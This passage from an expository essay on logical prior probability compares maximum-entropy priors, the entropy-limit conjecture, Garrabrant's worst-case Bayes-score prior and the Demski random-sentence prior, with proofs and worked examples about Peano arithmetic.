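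Entropies are hard to compare in an infinite domain because they can grow without limit. With one predicate, for example, the uniform distribution has an entropy of n bits for n objects. Williamson therefore compares distributions on finite parts of the language. Let Hₙ(P) be the entropy of P over descriptions of the first n named objects. P has greater entropy than Q if Hₙ(P) > Hₙ(Q) for all sufficiently large n. A distribution is maximal if it satisfies the premises and no other distribution that satisfies them has greater entropy.

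This definition pushes the probability of "everything is U" as low as the premises allow. For large n, the highest possible entropy is about 0.3n + 0.88 bits if the claim has probability 0.7, and about 0.4n + 0.97 bits if it has probability 0.6. Landes and colleagues prove that if, for example, a premise requires the probability to be between 0.2 and 0.9, the maximal distribution sets it to exactly 0.2. If we require only that the probability be positive, there is no maximal distribution, because a smaller positive value always gives greater entropy. To keep the probability above zero, we therefore have to choose an exact minimum. Alternatively, we could maximise something else, such as a sum of the entropies of individual sentences that gives shorter sentences more weight.

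A similar problem arises if a premise contains a universal claim without giving it a probability of its own. Suppose the premise is that "t₂ is U or everything is R" has probability 0.9. The maximal distribution then gives "t₂ is U" probability 0.9 and "everything is R" probability 0.

The reply therefore works for someone who already has a premise about the universal claim. It doesn't explain how to reach that premise from examples, because Williamson treats learning from a sample as a separate statistical problem, to be solved before applying the logic. If a sample supports a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 that the next object is U, that range becomes a premise, and maximising entropy selects 0.7, the value closest to 1/2. Williamson counts this separation as an advantage over Carnap's approach, which always treats the order of the objects as irrelevant. But a weak prior has to leave general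 claims open before anyone adds a premise about them, and maximising entropy gives them an initial probability of 0 or 1.

### When is there a unique maximum?

Williamson's framework allows relation symbols and names, but not function symbols or an equality symbol. It includes the Gaifman condition, but this excludes less than in arithmetic, where the names 0, 1, 2, ... refer only to the ordinary numbers. Williamson's names t₁, t₂, t₃, ... have no fixed meaning, so they can cover all the objects in any countable structure, including a nonstandard model of PA.

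The simplest premises have no quantifiers and give each sentence a fixed probability or a range that includes its endpoints. If such premises are consistent, they have a unique maximal distribution. We can find it by maximising entropy over the finitely many atomic sentences the premises mention and deciding all others by fair coin tosses.

Many premises with quantifiers reduce to this case. We replace each one with what Williamson calls its support, which drops the parts that have probability 0 or 1 under the uniform distribution. This is how "t₂ is U or everything is R" became "t₂ is U". If the resulting premises are consistent, there is again a unique maximum, and a program can decide what follows from the premises. The drawback is that every sentence without names again gets probability 0 or 1.

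The premise that "everything is U" has probability 0.7 needs a more general theorem, because the uniform distribution gives "everything is U" probability 0. For each n, we find the highest value of Hₙ that any distribution satisfying the premises can reach. If one such distribution has values of Hₙ that get arbitrarily close to these maximums as n grows, that distribution is the unique maximal one.

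Other premises have no maximal distribution. Landes and colleagues cite Rafiee Rad's proof of this for ∃x∀y Rxy, which means that some object has the relation R to every object. Suppose we pick this object at random from the first ten and settle everything else by coin tosses. Picking it from the first hundred instead adds about 3.3 bits of entropy when n is large, and picking it from the first thousand adds as much again. This can go on forever, because no distribution gives infinitely many objects the same positive probability.

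Arithmetic needs axioms of the form "for every x there is a y", for example to state that every number has a successor. None of the results above shows that a maximal distribution exists when the premises are the axioms of Robinson arithmetic. Even if one exists, it would still depend on counting descriptions, and we have no reason to expect it to give reasonable probabilities to open sentences such as Con(PA).

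### The entropy-limit conjecture

Barnett and Paris proposed another way of maximising entropy in 2008. They interpret the premises as statements about a domain with exactly n objects, so that "everything is U" means "t₁ is U and ... and tₙ is U". They then find the highest-entropy distribution for each n and take the limit as n grows. This limit is often easier to calculate than a maximal distribution for the whole language. But the method fails if the premises have no finite models, as with Robinson arithmetic or the statement that R is a strict ordering in which every object has a greater one.

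A related method, called random worlds, takes the finite structures that fit the known facts and gives each sentence a probability equal to the proportion of them in which it is true. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* shows that entropy helps in calculating these proportions in many cases, but describes limits to the connection, especially for predicates with more than one place.

According to the entropy-limit conjecture, which Williamson stated in 2017, the two ways of maximising entropy agree whenever Barnett and Paris's limit exists and satisfies the premises. In that case, the limit should be the only maximal distribution. Researchers have proved this for several kinds of premise:

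- premises that are certain and use only one-place predicates
- premises that are certain and consist of "there exist" quantifiers followed by a formula without quantifiers
- a single premise that is certain and consists of "for all" quantifiers followed by a formula without quantifiers
- a premise with a fixed probability, if the conjecture holds both for that premise and for its negation

Landes and colleagues proved the last two cases. For universal premises, they count the ways to extend each description of the first few objects to n objects without violating the premise. If one description has vanishingly few extensions compared with another, moving probability from the first to the second increases the entropy. Among the remaining descriptions, the entropy is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the numbers of extensions. Barnett and Paris's limit has these probabilities,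 so every other distribution that satisfies the premise has lower entropy.

Williamson lists the general conjecture as one of the field's central open questions, and no proof or counterexample appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. He argues that a proof would support the idea of a single correct inductive logic, because two different definitions would give the same probabilities. But both definitions start from the assumption that all descriptions of the objects are equally likely, so their agreement would not be independent evidence for that assumption. Without premises, both give "everything is U" probability 0.

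## Can entropy be combined with a preference for short sentences?

We can combine entropy with a preference for short sentences by measuring our uncertainty about sentences instead of about descriptions of objects. Maximising entropy over descriptions gave "everything is U" probability 0 in an infinite domain. If that sentence contributes its own term to the total entropy, giving it probability 0 lowers the total. A language has infinitely many sentences, so we multiply each sentence's term by its weight μ(φ), which keeps the total finite and makes short sentences count most.

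### Weighted entropy

At the December 2013 workshop, Paul Christiano suggested defining the prior as the maximum of something like entropy, with computability in mind. In the simplest version that Hahn describes, the prior is the coherent P with the highest value of

−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where the sum is over all sentences φ. Hahn's formula has no minus sign, which must be a slip. Without it, the total would never be above 0 and every complete theory would reach 0, so the rule would reward certainty.

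The sum converges because −p log p always lies between 0 and about 0.53 bits, its value at p = 1/e ≈ 0.37, and the weights add up to at most 1. The total is therefore at most about 0.53 bits for every P. The long sentences together contribute very little, so the total changes continuously with P. Any sequence of coherent distributions also has a subsequence that converges on every sentence to a coherent limit, so some coherent distribution reaches the maximum. Only one does, because −p log p is strictly concave and the average of two different maximizing distributions would have a higher total.

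This prior is non-dogmatic. Suppose P(φ) = 0 for some consistent φ, and move a small share ε of the probability to a complete theory that contains φ. The term for φ rises from 0 to μ(φ) ε log(1/ε), while all the other terms together lose at most 0.53ε. If ε is small enough, log(1/ε) is greater than 0.53/μ(φ), so the total rises. The distribution with the highest total therefore gives φ a positive probability. In particular, "everything is U" no longer gets probability 0.

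Hahn calls this version naive and says that none of the workshop's ideas was polished enough to be a complete proposal.

### Guarding against the worst model

Scott Garrabrant proposed a prior based on a game. We write down a probability P(φ) for every sentence, and an adversary then picks a model M of the base theory. For each sentence, we score the logarithm of the probability we gave to its actual truth value, multiplied by μ(φ). The weights here add up to exactly 1. The total is the Bayes score:

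Bayes(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log P(φ) over the sentences true in M + Σ μ(φ) log(1 − P(φ)) over the sentences false in M.

The score is never positive. If P assigns 1/2 to every sentence, its score is −1 bit in every model. The worst-case score of P is the greatest lower bound of its scores across all models, and Garrabrant's prior is the P with the highest worst-case score. He allows P to be any function from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1, and proves that the best P exists, is unique and is coherent.

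To prove that it exists, let m be the least upper bound of all worst-case scores, and take assignments P₁, P₂, ... whose worst-case scores tend to m. Some subsequence converges on the first sentence, a further subsequence of it also converges on the second, and so on. Taking the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on gives a sequence that converges on every sentence to a limit P. Suppose that P scored less than m in some model M. No term of the score is positive, so finitely many sentences would already bring it below m. The score from finitely many sentences changes continuously with the probabilities, so assignments late in the sequence would also score below m in M by a fixed margin, and their worst-case scores could not tend to m.

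To prove that it is unique, suppose that P₁ and P₂ both have the best worst-case score but differ on φ. Garrabrant combines them into

P₃ = √(P₁P₂) / (√(P₁P₂) + √((1 − P₁)(1 − P₂))).

The denominator is at most 1, and less than 1 if the two probabilities differ. The logarithmic score of P₃ is therefore the average of the scores of P₁ and P₂ plus a bonus, which is the same whether the sentence is true or false. For example, if P₁(φ) = 0.2 and P₂(φ) = 0.8, then P₃(φ) = 0.5 and the bonus is about 0.32 μ(φ) bits. The adversary cannot avoid this bonus, so P₃ has a better worst-case score than P₁ and P₂, which contradicts the assumption that theirs was the best.

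The proof of coherence uses a similar idea. If P gave a refutable sentence a positive probability, reducing that probability to 0 would raise the score by the same amount in every model. The same is true of raising a theorem's probability to 1. In the remaining case, P(φ) differs from P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). Garrabrant then multiplies the odds of φ by 2^(x/μ(φ)) and divides the odds of each conjunction by the same expression with that conjunction's weight in place of μ(φ), choosing x so that the new probability of φ equals the sum of the new probabilities of the conjunctions.

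Suppose, for example, that all three sentences have probability 1/2 and the same weight w. Doubling the odds of φ and halving those of the conjunctions gives 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Whether φ ∧ ψ is true, φ ∧ ¬ψ is true, or φ is false, the new assignment gives probability 2/3 to the actual truth values of two of the sentences and 1/3 to that of the third. The score therefore rises by w(2 log(4/3) + log(2/3)), or about 0.245w, in every model. An assignment that allows such an improvement does not have the best worst-case score, so the best assignment must be coherent.

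Garrabrant also proves the converse, that if P is coherent, no other assignment can beat it in every model by at least some fixed positive amount. He suggests measuring an assignment's incoherence by the largest possible improvement on it. This measure could be useful for programs, which can only approach a coherent distribution over a theory like PA through incoherent guesses.

### How small can the probabilities be?

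Since answering 1/2 everywhere guarantees a score of −1, the best assignment must score at least −1 in every model. If φ is consistent with the base theory, it is true in some model. Its own term there is μ(φ) log P(φ), and the other terms are not positive, so this term must be at least −1. Therefore

P(φ) ≥ 2^(−1/μ(φ)).

This is never 0, so the prior is non-dogmatic, but the guarantee is very weak. If φ has a 10-bit code, its weight is 1/1024 and the guaranteed minimum is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹. Hahn's requirement is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If φ predicts the answers to yes-or-no questions that would otherwise have even odds, it needs 20 correct predictions to rise from a probability of 2⁻¹⁰ to 0.999, and 1,034 to get there from 2⁻¹⁰²⁴. For a 200-bit sentence, the guarantee ensures only that about 10⁶⁰ correct predictions are enough.

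The actual probabilities may be much higher than this minimum, but a small example shows that they can also be extremely low. Let U, V and W be sentences of which at most one can be true. Suppose each has weight 0.33, "at least one of them is true" has weight 0.01, and we ignore all other sentences. The best assignment gives U, V and W probabilities of almost exactly 1/3. If a is the probability that none of them is true, the scores are as follows:

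- If U is true, the score is −(0.33 log 3 + 0.66 log 1.5), or about −0.909. V and W give the same result.
- If none is true, the score is −(0.99 log 1.5 + 0.01 log(1/a)), or about −0.579 − 0.01 log(1/a).

The best assignment makes these scores equal, which requires log(1/a) = 33. So a is 2⁻³³, or about 10⁻¹⁰, far below the weight of 0.01. Halving that weight squares the probability, to about 10⁻²⁰. The probability is so small because uncertainty about U, V and W is greatest when their probabilities are as close to 1/2 as possible. Any probability that none of them is true pushes all three further below 1/2, and the sentence expressing this possibility has too little weight to make up for the lost uncertainty.

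The guarantee is even less useful for infinite lists of axioms. If the base theory is Robinson arithmetic, the conjunction of the first n induction axioms gets longer as n grows, so its guaranteed minimum probability tends to 0. Garrabrant's proofs don't show that PA as a whole has positive probability.

Garrabrant published this prior because he found its properties interesting, but he thought it was not nearly as good as the Demski prior, which draws random sentences one after another, or the modified Demski prior.

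### Two definitions of the same prior

Garrabrant's prior also maximises a weighted entropy. This follows a general connection between entropy and games that Grünwald and Dawid study in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (2004). In their game, a decision maker chooses a distribution, and Nature chooses the true one from a permitted set. If the decision maker's losses are logarithmic, the distribution with the highest entropy can be both Nature's best choice and the decision maker's safest one. Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticise maximising entropy, but think this result might be a plausible justification for it.

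Let h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. Let P* be the coherent distribution that maximises the sum of μ(φ) h(P(φ)) over all sentences φ, and let H be this maximum. If we draw a complete theory from a coherent distribution P and score P against it, the average loss (the negative of the score) equals this sum for P. Any other assignment scored against theories drawn from P has an average loss at least as large.

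To see that P* never loses more than H, take any complete theory T, move a small share ε of the probability from P* to T, and call the result P′. Draw a theory from P′ and score P′ against it. The average loss is at most H, because H is the maximum. But with probability 1 − ε the theory comes from P*, and the average loss in that case is at least H. So P′ loses at most H when the theory is T. As ε tends to 0, P′ tends to P*, so P* also loses at most H when T is true. No assignment can guarantee a smaller loss, since each loses at least H on average when the theory comes from P*. Therefore P* has the best worst-case score and is Garrabrant's prior.

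This proposal is nearly the same as Christiano's. P* maximises Christiano's sum with slightly different weights, because each sentence's weight now also counts towards its negation.

Garrabrant conjectured that his prior has the same score in every model. The argument also shows that this holds with probability 1, because the loss averages H and never exceeds H. It leaves open whether some theories in a set of probability 0 have a better score.

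Garrabrant's prior is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to it. At stage N, the program takes the first N sentences, discards the truth assignments that the first N theorems rule out, and finds the probabilities with the best worst-case score over the remaining assignments. These probabilities converge to the prior because every inconsistent assignment is eventually discarded. Like any limit-computable prior over PA, it gives some true Π₁ sentence a probability below 1.

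### Staying close to a mixture

Hutter and colleagues first build a prior ξ as a weighted mixture, then use entropy to adjust it to what a person already believes.

This is the mixture from the second section, except that the list χ₁, χ₂, ... contains only sentences that have a separating model, and the model chosen for each is separating. Each of these models satisfies the Gaifman condition, so the mixture does too. The components can also be distributions instead of single models. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior gives positive probability to all the χᵢ if and only if it is a mixture, with positive weights, of distributions P₁, P₂, ... such that Pᵢ(χᵢ) = 1. We can therefore replace the weights 1/(i(i + 1)) with ones that depend on the length of χᵢ.

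Now suppose that a person has definite probabilities for finitely many sentences φ₁, ..., φₙ. Many distributions usually agree with them, and Hutter and colleagues look for the least informative one. They argue that "least informative" has no absolute meaning, so they measure the information that P adds to ξ. For the first k sentences in a list of the whole language, the relative entropy is

Σ P(ψ) log(P(ψ)/ξ(ψ)),

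where ψ ranges over the 2ᵏ conjunctions that state which of the k sentences are true. This sum never falls as k grows, so it tends to a limit, which may be infinite. The limit does not depend on the order of the list. It is 0 if P = ξ.

The closest distribution to ξ has a simple form. The n sentences divide the complete theories into at most 2ⁿ cells, according to which of the sentences they contain. The relative entropy is the sum of two parts: the divergence between the cells' probabilities, and the average divergence inside the cells. The person's beliefs only constrain the cells' probabilities, so we can make the second part 0 by leaving the proportions inside each cell as they were in ξ. This gives

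P(φ) = Σ P(ψ) ξ(φ | ψ),

where ψ now ranges over the cells. The first part is strictly convex in the cells' probabilities, so it has a unique minimum. If ξ satisfies the Gaifman condition, P does too.

We can apply this to the first section's toy distribution. The middle column fits the belief that A has probability 0.5, and the last column fits the belief that A and B both do:

| Complete theory | ξ | P(A) = 0.5 | P(A) = P(B) = 0.5 |
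|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.225 |
| A true, B false | 0.3 | 0.214 | 0.275 |
| A false, B true | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.275 |
| A false, B false | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.225 |

In the middle column, the rows where A is true keep their ratio of 4 to 3. The last column multiplies each row of ξ by one factor if A is true, another if B is true, and a constant that makes the total 1. The result still reflects ξ, since A and B are not quite independent. If the person is certain of φ₁, ..., φₙ, only one cell remains, and the method gives the same result as ordinary conditioning.

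The method works only if the person's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for A ∧ B are inconsistent because A ∨ B would need probability 1.1. Hutter and colleagues prove that a coherent distribution can match the stated probabilities if and only if the cells can be given non-negative probabilities that add up to 1, agree with the stated probabilities, and are 0 for every cell without a model. For the distribution to satisfy the Gaifman condition as well, every cell without a separating model must have probability 0. Twenty sentences can produce more than a million cells, and no program can determine in general which of them have models.

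The conditions are easier to check if, for any two sentences on the list, either one implies the other or they exclude each other. It is then enough that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that, whenever mutually exclusive sentences all imply another sentence, their probabilities add up to at most its probability, and to exactly its probability if it is equivalent to their disjunction. The list should also include a theorem such as 0 = 0, with probability 1. Otherwise these conditions would allow two mutually exclusive sentences to have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6.

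For arithmetic, the choice of ξ matters. Suppose a person is certain of Robinson arithmetic and gives Con(PA) probability 0.6. The cell with ¬Con(PA) needs probability 0.4, but it has no separating model, so ξ gives it probability 0. Rescaling cannot raise a probability of 0, and every distribution that fits the person's beliefs is infinitely far from ξ. We can instead start with the mixture that chooses a model for every sentence that has one. This mixture gives both Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA) positive probability, but it does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, which no weak prior can satisfy.

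### What the weights change

Raising a sentence's weight in a mixture makes the sentence more probable, because the weight is a share of the probability. In Garrabrant's prior, the weight instead measures how much an error about the sentence counts, so raising it moves the sentence's probability towards 1/2.

Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is true, that B and C have equal weights, and that the three weights add up to 1. If we ignore all other sentences and let the mixture give each sentence's weight to the theory in which it is true, the results are:

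| Weight of A | P(A) in Garrabrant's prior | P(A) in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.9 |

Garrabrant's prior is less sensitive to the weights here, but this is not always so. In the example with U, V and W, halving a single weight reduced a probability from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰. In a mixture with fixed components, halving one weight and rescaling the others reduces any probability by at most a factor of two, which one more correct prediction can make up for.

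However, the weights determine much less of a mixture than of Christiano's or Garrabrant's prior. Their definitions each give exactly one prior once we have chosen the base theory and μ, but a mixture also requires a choice of components. That choice alone can decide whether PA has positive probability. Adjusting the mixture to fit a person's beliefs does not remove the dependence on components, because the proportions inside each cell still come from ξ.

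The post *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* questions the preference for short sentences itself. It compares several proposals, including the Demski prior and a 2014 report by Christiano, and asks what information we have that longer sentences are less likely. Its author accepts that the preference is essential for guarantees about learning from examples, but still has reservations.

All these constructions must give some sentences more weight than others, because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite total only if they tend to 0. This doesn't explain why the weights should depend on length. A lower weight also doesn't always mean a lower probability. For example, φ ∨ ψ is longer than φ, but it is at least as probable in every coherent distribution.

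## What happens when theories are built from random short sentences or programs?

Drawing random sentences and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept produces a coherent prior. Every consistent sentence is at least as probable under this prior as its chance of coming up in a single draw. A mixture requires choosing a theory for each sentence, but this method avoids that choice by using the weights on sentences as the chances of drawing them. If we instead draw programs that print lists of sentences, Peano arithmetic (PA) also gets positive probability.

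### Why the universal prior is not enough

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior favours short descriptions, but it is a prior over strings of 1s and 0s. It is defined using a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine if its input begins with the right code. The universal prior M gives each string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input is a series of coin tosses. For every computable distribution P over sequences, there is a positive constant α such that M(x) > αP(x) for every x. If α is 1/1000, for example, M needs about ten more bits of evidence than P to reach the same conclusion, however long the sequence is.

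To apply M to logic, we could let the n-th bit stand for the truth value of the n-th sentence and condition on the bits for the sentences we accept. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) gives two reasons not to do this.

First, nothing in M connects the bits to logic. After we condition on A being true, M still gives some probability to ¬A being true and does not give probability 1 to A's other consequences.

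The second is about order. M is a mixture of programs that print their bits in sequence, but a program that starts from axioms finds their consequences in whatever order the proofs turn up. It may prove sentence 40 before sentence 7, or never settle sentence 7 at all. Demski considers letting programs print pairs such as (40, 1), which sets bit 40 to 1. A program might later print (40, 0), so he compares three rules for conflicts:

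- M′₁ uses the first pair for each position.
- M′₂ throws out any program that prints conflicting pairs.
- M′₃ uses the latest pair, and ignores a position if the program keeps changing its value forever.

Each rule allows at least as much as the one before. For example, a program under M′₂ can imitate one under M′₁ by checking its own output and holding back any second pair for the same position. But no program can approximate M′₃, and none of the three rules makes the bits consistent when we read them as sentences. Demski therefore builds logical consistency into the random process itself.

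### Drawing one sentence at a time

The process starts with the base theory and repeats two steps forever:

- Draw a random sentence, independently of the earlier draws.
- Keep it if it is consistent with the base theory and all the sentences kept so far. Otherwise discard it.

The Demski prior gives φ the probability that the process ever keeps φ. Demski draws sentences from a simple random grammar, which chooses each connective, quantifier or symbol with a fixed probability. For instance, it numbers a variable one digit at a time, choosing each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stopping with probability 1/11. Let w(φ) be the probability that a single draw produces φ. This is positive for every sentence but very small for long ones. No program can carry out the second step, because consistency is not computable, but the process still defines a distribution.

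To prove that the prior is coherent, we show that the kept sentences form a complete theory with probability 1. Take any sentence φ. At every stage, at least one of φ and ¬φ is consistent with the sentences kept so far, since otherwise those sentences would be inconsistent. Until the process keeps φ or ¬φ, each draw therefore adds one of them with probability at least c, the smaller of w(φ) and w(¬φ). The probability that neither has been kept after n draws is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the process eventually keeps φ or ¬φ with probability 1. Since there are only countably many sentences, with probability 1 this holds for all of them at once.

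The set of kept sentences is consistent by compactness, because every finite subset is consistent. It is also closed under proof, because if the kept sentences imply φ, the process can never keep ¬φ and so must keep φ. With probability 1, a run therefore produces a complete theory extending the base theory, so the prior is coherent by the easy direction of Gaifman's theorem.

If φ is consistent with the base theory, then P(φ) ≥ w(φ), because the first draw produces φ with probability w(φ) and the process keeps it. The true minimum is slightly higher, because the process ignores draws that contradict the base theory. If a share W of draws is consistent with the base theory, φ is the first sentence kept with probability w(φ)/W.

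Random draws can also produce a finite theory one axiom at a time. The probability that the first seven draws give the axioms of Robinson arithmetic in a particular order is the product of the seven axioms' probabilities. The axioms can appear in 7! = 5,040 orders, so the theory's probability is at least 5,040 times that product, which saves about 12 bits compared with a single order.

Hahn describes the same process, with each sentence φ drawn with probability w(φ) proportional to its weight μ(φ). Since the weights add up to at most 1, w(φ) is at least μ(φ), and the prior meets his minimum of 2⁻ⁿ. His version also skips sentences that already follow from earlier ones. The only effect is that the process can stop when the mathematician considers only a finite set S of sentences. As S grows, the probabilities converge to those of the full Demski prior, regardless of the order in which sentences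 are added to S. This is because the full process almost certainly settles φ within N draws for some large N, and a large enough S contains nearly everything those draws could produce, along with the proofs needed to check it. Hahn considered Demski's prior the closest existing proposal to a satisfactory one, despite Paul Christiano's objection that it handles frequencies badly.

### A worked example

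Take two atomic sentences a and b with no axioms, and suppose that the grammar produces only six sentences:

- a and ¬a, each with chance 1/4
- b, ¬b, a → b and ¬(a → b), each with chance 1/8

The table divides the total probability according to the first sentence drawn. All the numbers are in ninety-sixths:

| First sentence | Chance | a ∧ b | a ∧ ¬b | ¬a ∧ b | ¬a ∧ ¬b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
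| a | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬a | 24 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| b | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ¬b | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| a → b | 12 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| ¬(a → b) | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 96 | 23 | 30 | 21 | 22 |

In the first row, a is true and b is undecided. The draws b and a → b would make b true, while ¬b and ¬(a → b) would make it false. Each pair has a total chance of 1/4, so the row splits equally. The next three rows also split equally. The last row doesn't split, because ¬(a → b) is true only if a is true and b is false.

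The row for a → b takes more work. This sentence leaves three possibilities, and the process now discards ¬(a → b) and learns nothing from a second a → b. The next informative sentence is therefore a with probability 1/3, ¬a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/6 or ¬b with probability 1/6:

- If it is a, then b must also be true.
- If it is ¬a, then b is still open, and b and ¬b are equally likely.
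- If it is b, then a is still open, and a and ¬a are equally likely.
- If it is ¬b, then a must also be false.

So a ∧ b gets 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12 of the row, ¬a ∧ b gets 1/6 + 1/12 = 3/12, and ¬a ∧ ¬b gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/12.

The resulting probabilities are coherent, unlike the drawing chances. P(a → b) = 66/96 and P(¬(a → b)) = 30/96 add up to 1, whereas the chances of drawing these two sentences add up to only 1/4. The sum P(a) + P(b) = 53/96 + 44/96 = 97/96 also equals P(a ∨ b) + P(a ∧ b) = 74/96 + 23/96. The probability of each of the six sentences is at least its drawing chance.

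The grammar gives a and ¬a the same chance, but a has a probability of about 0.55. This is because ¬(a → b) also implies a, and no other sentence fully offsets this by implying ¬a. Hahn infers that if every sentence has the same chance as its negation, then unconstrained atomic sentences have probability 1/2, but the example shows that this does not follow in general.

If we replace a → b and ¬(a → b) with ¬(a ∧ b) and a ∧ b, leaving the chances unchanged, we exchange b and ¬b throughout. The four outcomes now get 30, 23, 22 and 21 ninety-sixths, and the probability of b rises from about 0.46 to 0.54, although the two grammars can describe the same possibilities. The Demski prior draws the order at random, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list as the earlier coin tosses did, but the grammar determines the chances of different orders. The grammar's effect can be as large as we like. Since P(φ)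 is at least w(φ), a grammar that produces Con(PA) in 99% of its draws gives Con(PA) a probability of at least 0.99.

### Approximating the prior

Demski gives a program that approximates P(A) for any sentence A by imitating the process in rounds. In round t, the program draws random sentences and adds each one to a list. After each addition, it searches for a contradiction for time t and removes the new sentence if it finds one. The round ends when the list contains A or ¬A. The program then clears the list and starts round t + 1. Its estimate of P(A) is the proportion of rounds that ended with A.

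The estimates converge because, with high probability, the program needs to find only finitely many contradictions. Suppose N is large enough that the ideal process settles A within N draws with probability at least 0.99. Some finite set of sequences of N sentences also has total probability at least 0.99. Once t is large enough, the program finds every contradiction in those sequences, so the round agrees with the ideal process about A with probability at least 0.98. The same argument works for any other level of accuracy, and since the rounds are independent, the proportion tends to P(A).

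In the program as Demski describes it, a round may never end. This happens if the round keeps a contradiction that the program can't find in time t by itself, but from which it can quickly refute both A and ¬A. We can avoid this by abandoning round t after t draws, which does not affect the limit.

Estimates of the logical prior can fall as well as rise, unlike those of the universal prior. To approximate M(x), a program can start at 0 and only add probability, each time it finds another input that makes the machine print x. As Demski (2009) noted in *prior over assertions*, a mailing-list post, a program for the logical prior must also take probability away when a theory that implied A turns out to be inconsistent. He compared first-order logic to a machine with no command for halting but one for self-destruction, which withdraws everything the machine has printed. The estimates still settle,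 because each finite theory can gain and lose its share of the probability only once, and the longest theories have very small shares.

### Demski's conjecture

To compare how well his prior and universal priors predict sequences, Demski writes sequences in first-order logic. The constant s stands for the whole sequence, the constant r stands for an unknown remainder, and the functions zero(x) and one(x) put a 0 or a 1, respectively, in front of x. The sentence s = zero(zero(one(one(r)))) means that the sequence begins with 0011, and the probability of this sentence serves as the probability of 0011.

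He conjectured that the resulting prior is exponentially equivalent to M′₂. Two priors P₁ and P₂ are exponentially equivalent if there are positive constants α and β such that P₁(x) > αP₂(x)^β for every x, and the same is true with the priors exchanged. If β is 2, for example, reaching a conclusion from one prior might take about twice as much evidence as from the other. This relation is much weaker than the one between M and the computable distributions, where the extra evidence is a fixed number of bits.

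In one direction, Demski argues that a program can read its random input as a stream of sentences and print every pair that follows from them. If the stream were inconsistent, the program would print conflicting pairs and M′₂ would throw it out. This argument fails as it stands because, with probability 1, an endless stream of independent draws contains both 0 = 0 and its negation, so M′₂ would throw the program out. Demski's own process avoids this problem because it discards only the conflicting sentence and continues.

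In the other direction, first-order logic can describe computations, so each program's output follows from some set of axioms. The description may be longer than the program by a constant factor, so Demski expected only exponential equivalence. He called the whole argument insufficiently formal and left the statement as a conjecture.

### One sentence that implies all of PA

The minimum of w(φ) applies to individual sentences, and PA has infinitely many axioms. But Demski's language has infinitely many predicate symbols, and a single sentence that uses an extra one can imply every axiom of PA.

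We can use the spare symbol, a two-place predicate R, to talk about truth. We write axioms that make R(x, v) mean that the formula with code number x is true when its variables have the values coded by v. This takes finitely many axioms, which consist of enough arithmetic to handle codes and one axiom for each way of building formulas. For example, the axiom for conjunctions is that R holds of a conjunction exactly when it holds of both parts. For any particular arithmetical sentence φ, these axioms let us take φ apart step by step and prove that R holds of φ's code exactly when φ is true. We then add the axiom "R holds of every induction axiom". The conjunction of all these axioms is a sentence σ that implies each induction axiom. σ is consistent because it is true of the ordinary numbers when R is interpreted as truth.

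Every complete theory that contains σ also contains PA. The Demski prior therefore gives PA a probability of at least w(σ), which is positive.

Stephen Kleene devised the method, and William Craig and Robert Vaught refined it. *Satisfaction relations for proper classes* (2012) summarises their version, which uses new predicates for both the formulas and their truth. Their sentence is also conservative, meaning that it implies nothing in the original language that the original theory doesn't already prove. Accepting such a sentence commits a person to PA but leaves Con(PA) open. According to *On a question of Krajewski's* (2017), one extra two-place predicate is enough for any computably listable theory without finite models, not just PA. The Demski prior gives positive probability to every consistent theory of this kind that uses finitely many symbols and leaves a two-place predicate free.

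A similar method starts from ACA₀, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers. ACA₀ has finitely many axioms and proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. *The Small-Is-Very-Small Principle* (2018) shows that for every computably listable extension of PA, we can add finitely many axioms to ACA₀ so that it proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as that extension.

None of this works if the grammar produces only sentences in the bare language of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can replace R. No other trick can work either, because no consistent sentence of arithmetic implies all of PA. Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved this in 1952, and it is the same theorem that caused trouble for the coin tosses. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) describes a theorem used in one proof of it, published by Andrzej Mostowski the same year, that PA proves the consistency of each of its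 finite parts. The mailing-list post *PA with a few symbols* adds Michael Rabin's stronger result from 1961 that even an infinite set of arithmetical axioms can't be equivalent to PA if their complexity is bounded.

So in the bare language, no finite number of draws can guarantee PA, because the next draw may always negate an induction axiom that is still undecided. This does not prove that PA has probability 0. A single draw can protect many induction axioms at once by adding a strong part of PA together with a sentence that PA leaves open, and the argument does not settle whether the remaining risks make failure certain.

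Someone who cares only about arithmetic can still benefit from the extra symbols. They can draw sentences in the richer language and then look only at the probabilities of arithmetical sentences. These probabilities remain coherent, and PA still has positive probability.

### Drawing programs that print lists

Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant found a more direct method, the modified Demski prior. Garrabrant and colleagues published a version of it. The process feeds random bits to a universal machine and reads the output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. It keeps the whole list if it is consistent with the base theory and the lists kept so far, and otherwise discards the whole list. It repeats this forever with new random bits.

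The proof of coherence hardly changes. For every sentence φ, some program prints only φ and another prints only ¬φ, so each draw has a positive chance of settling φ.

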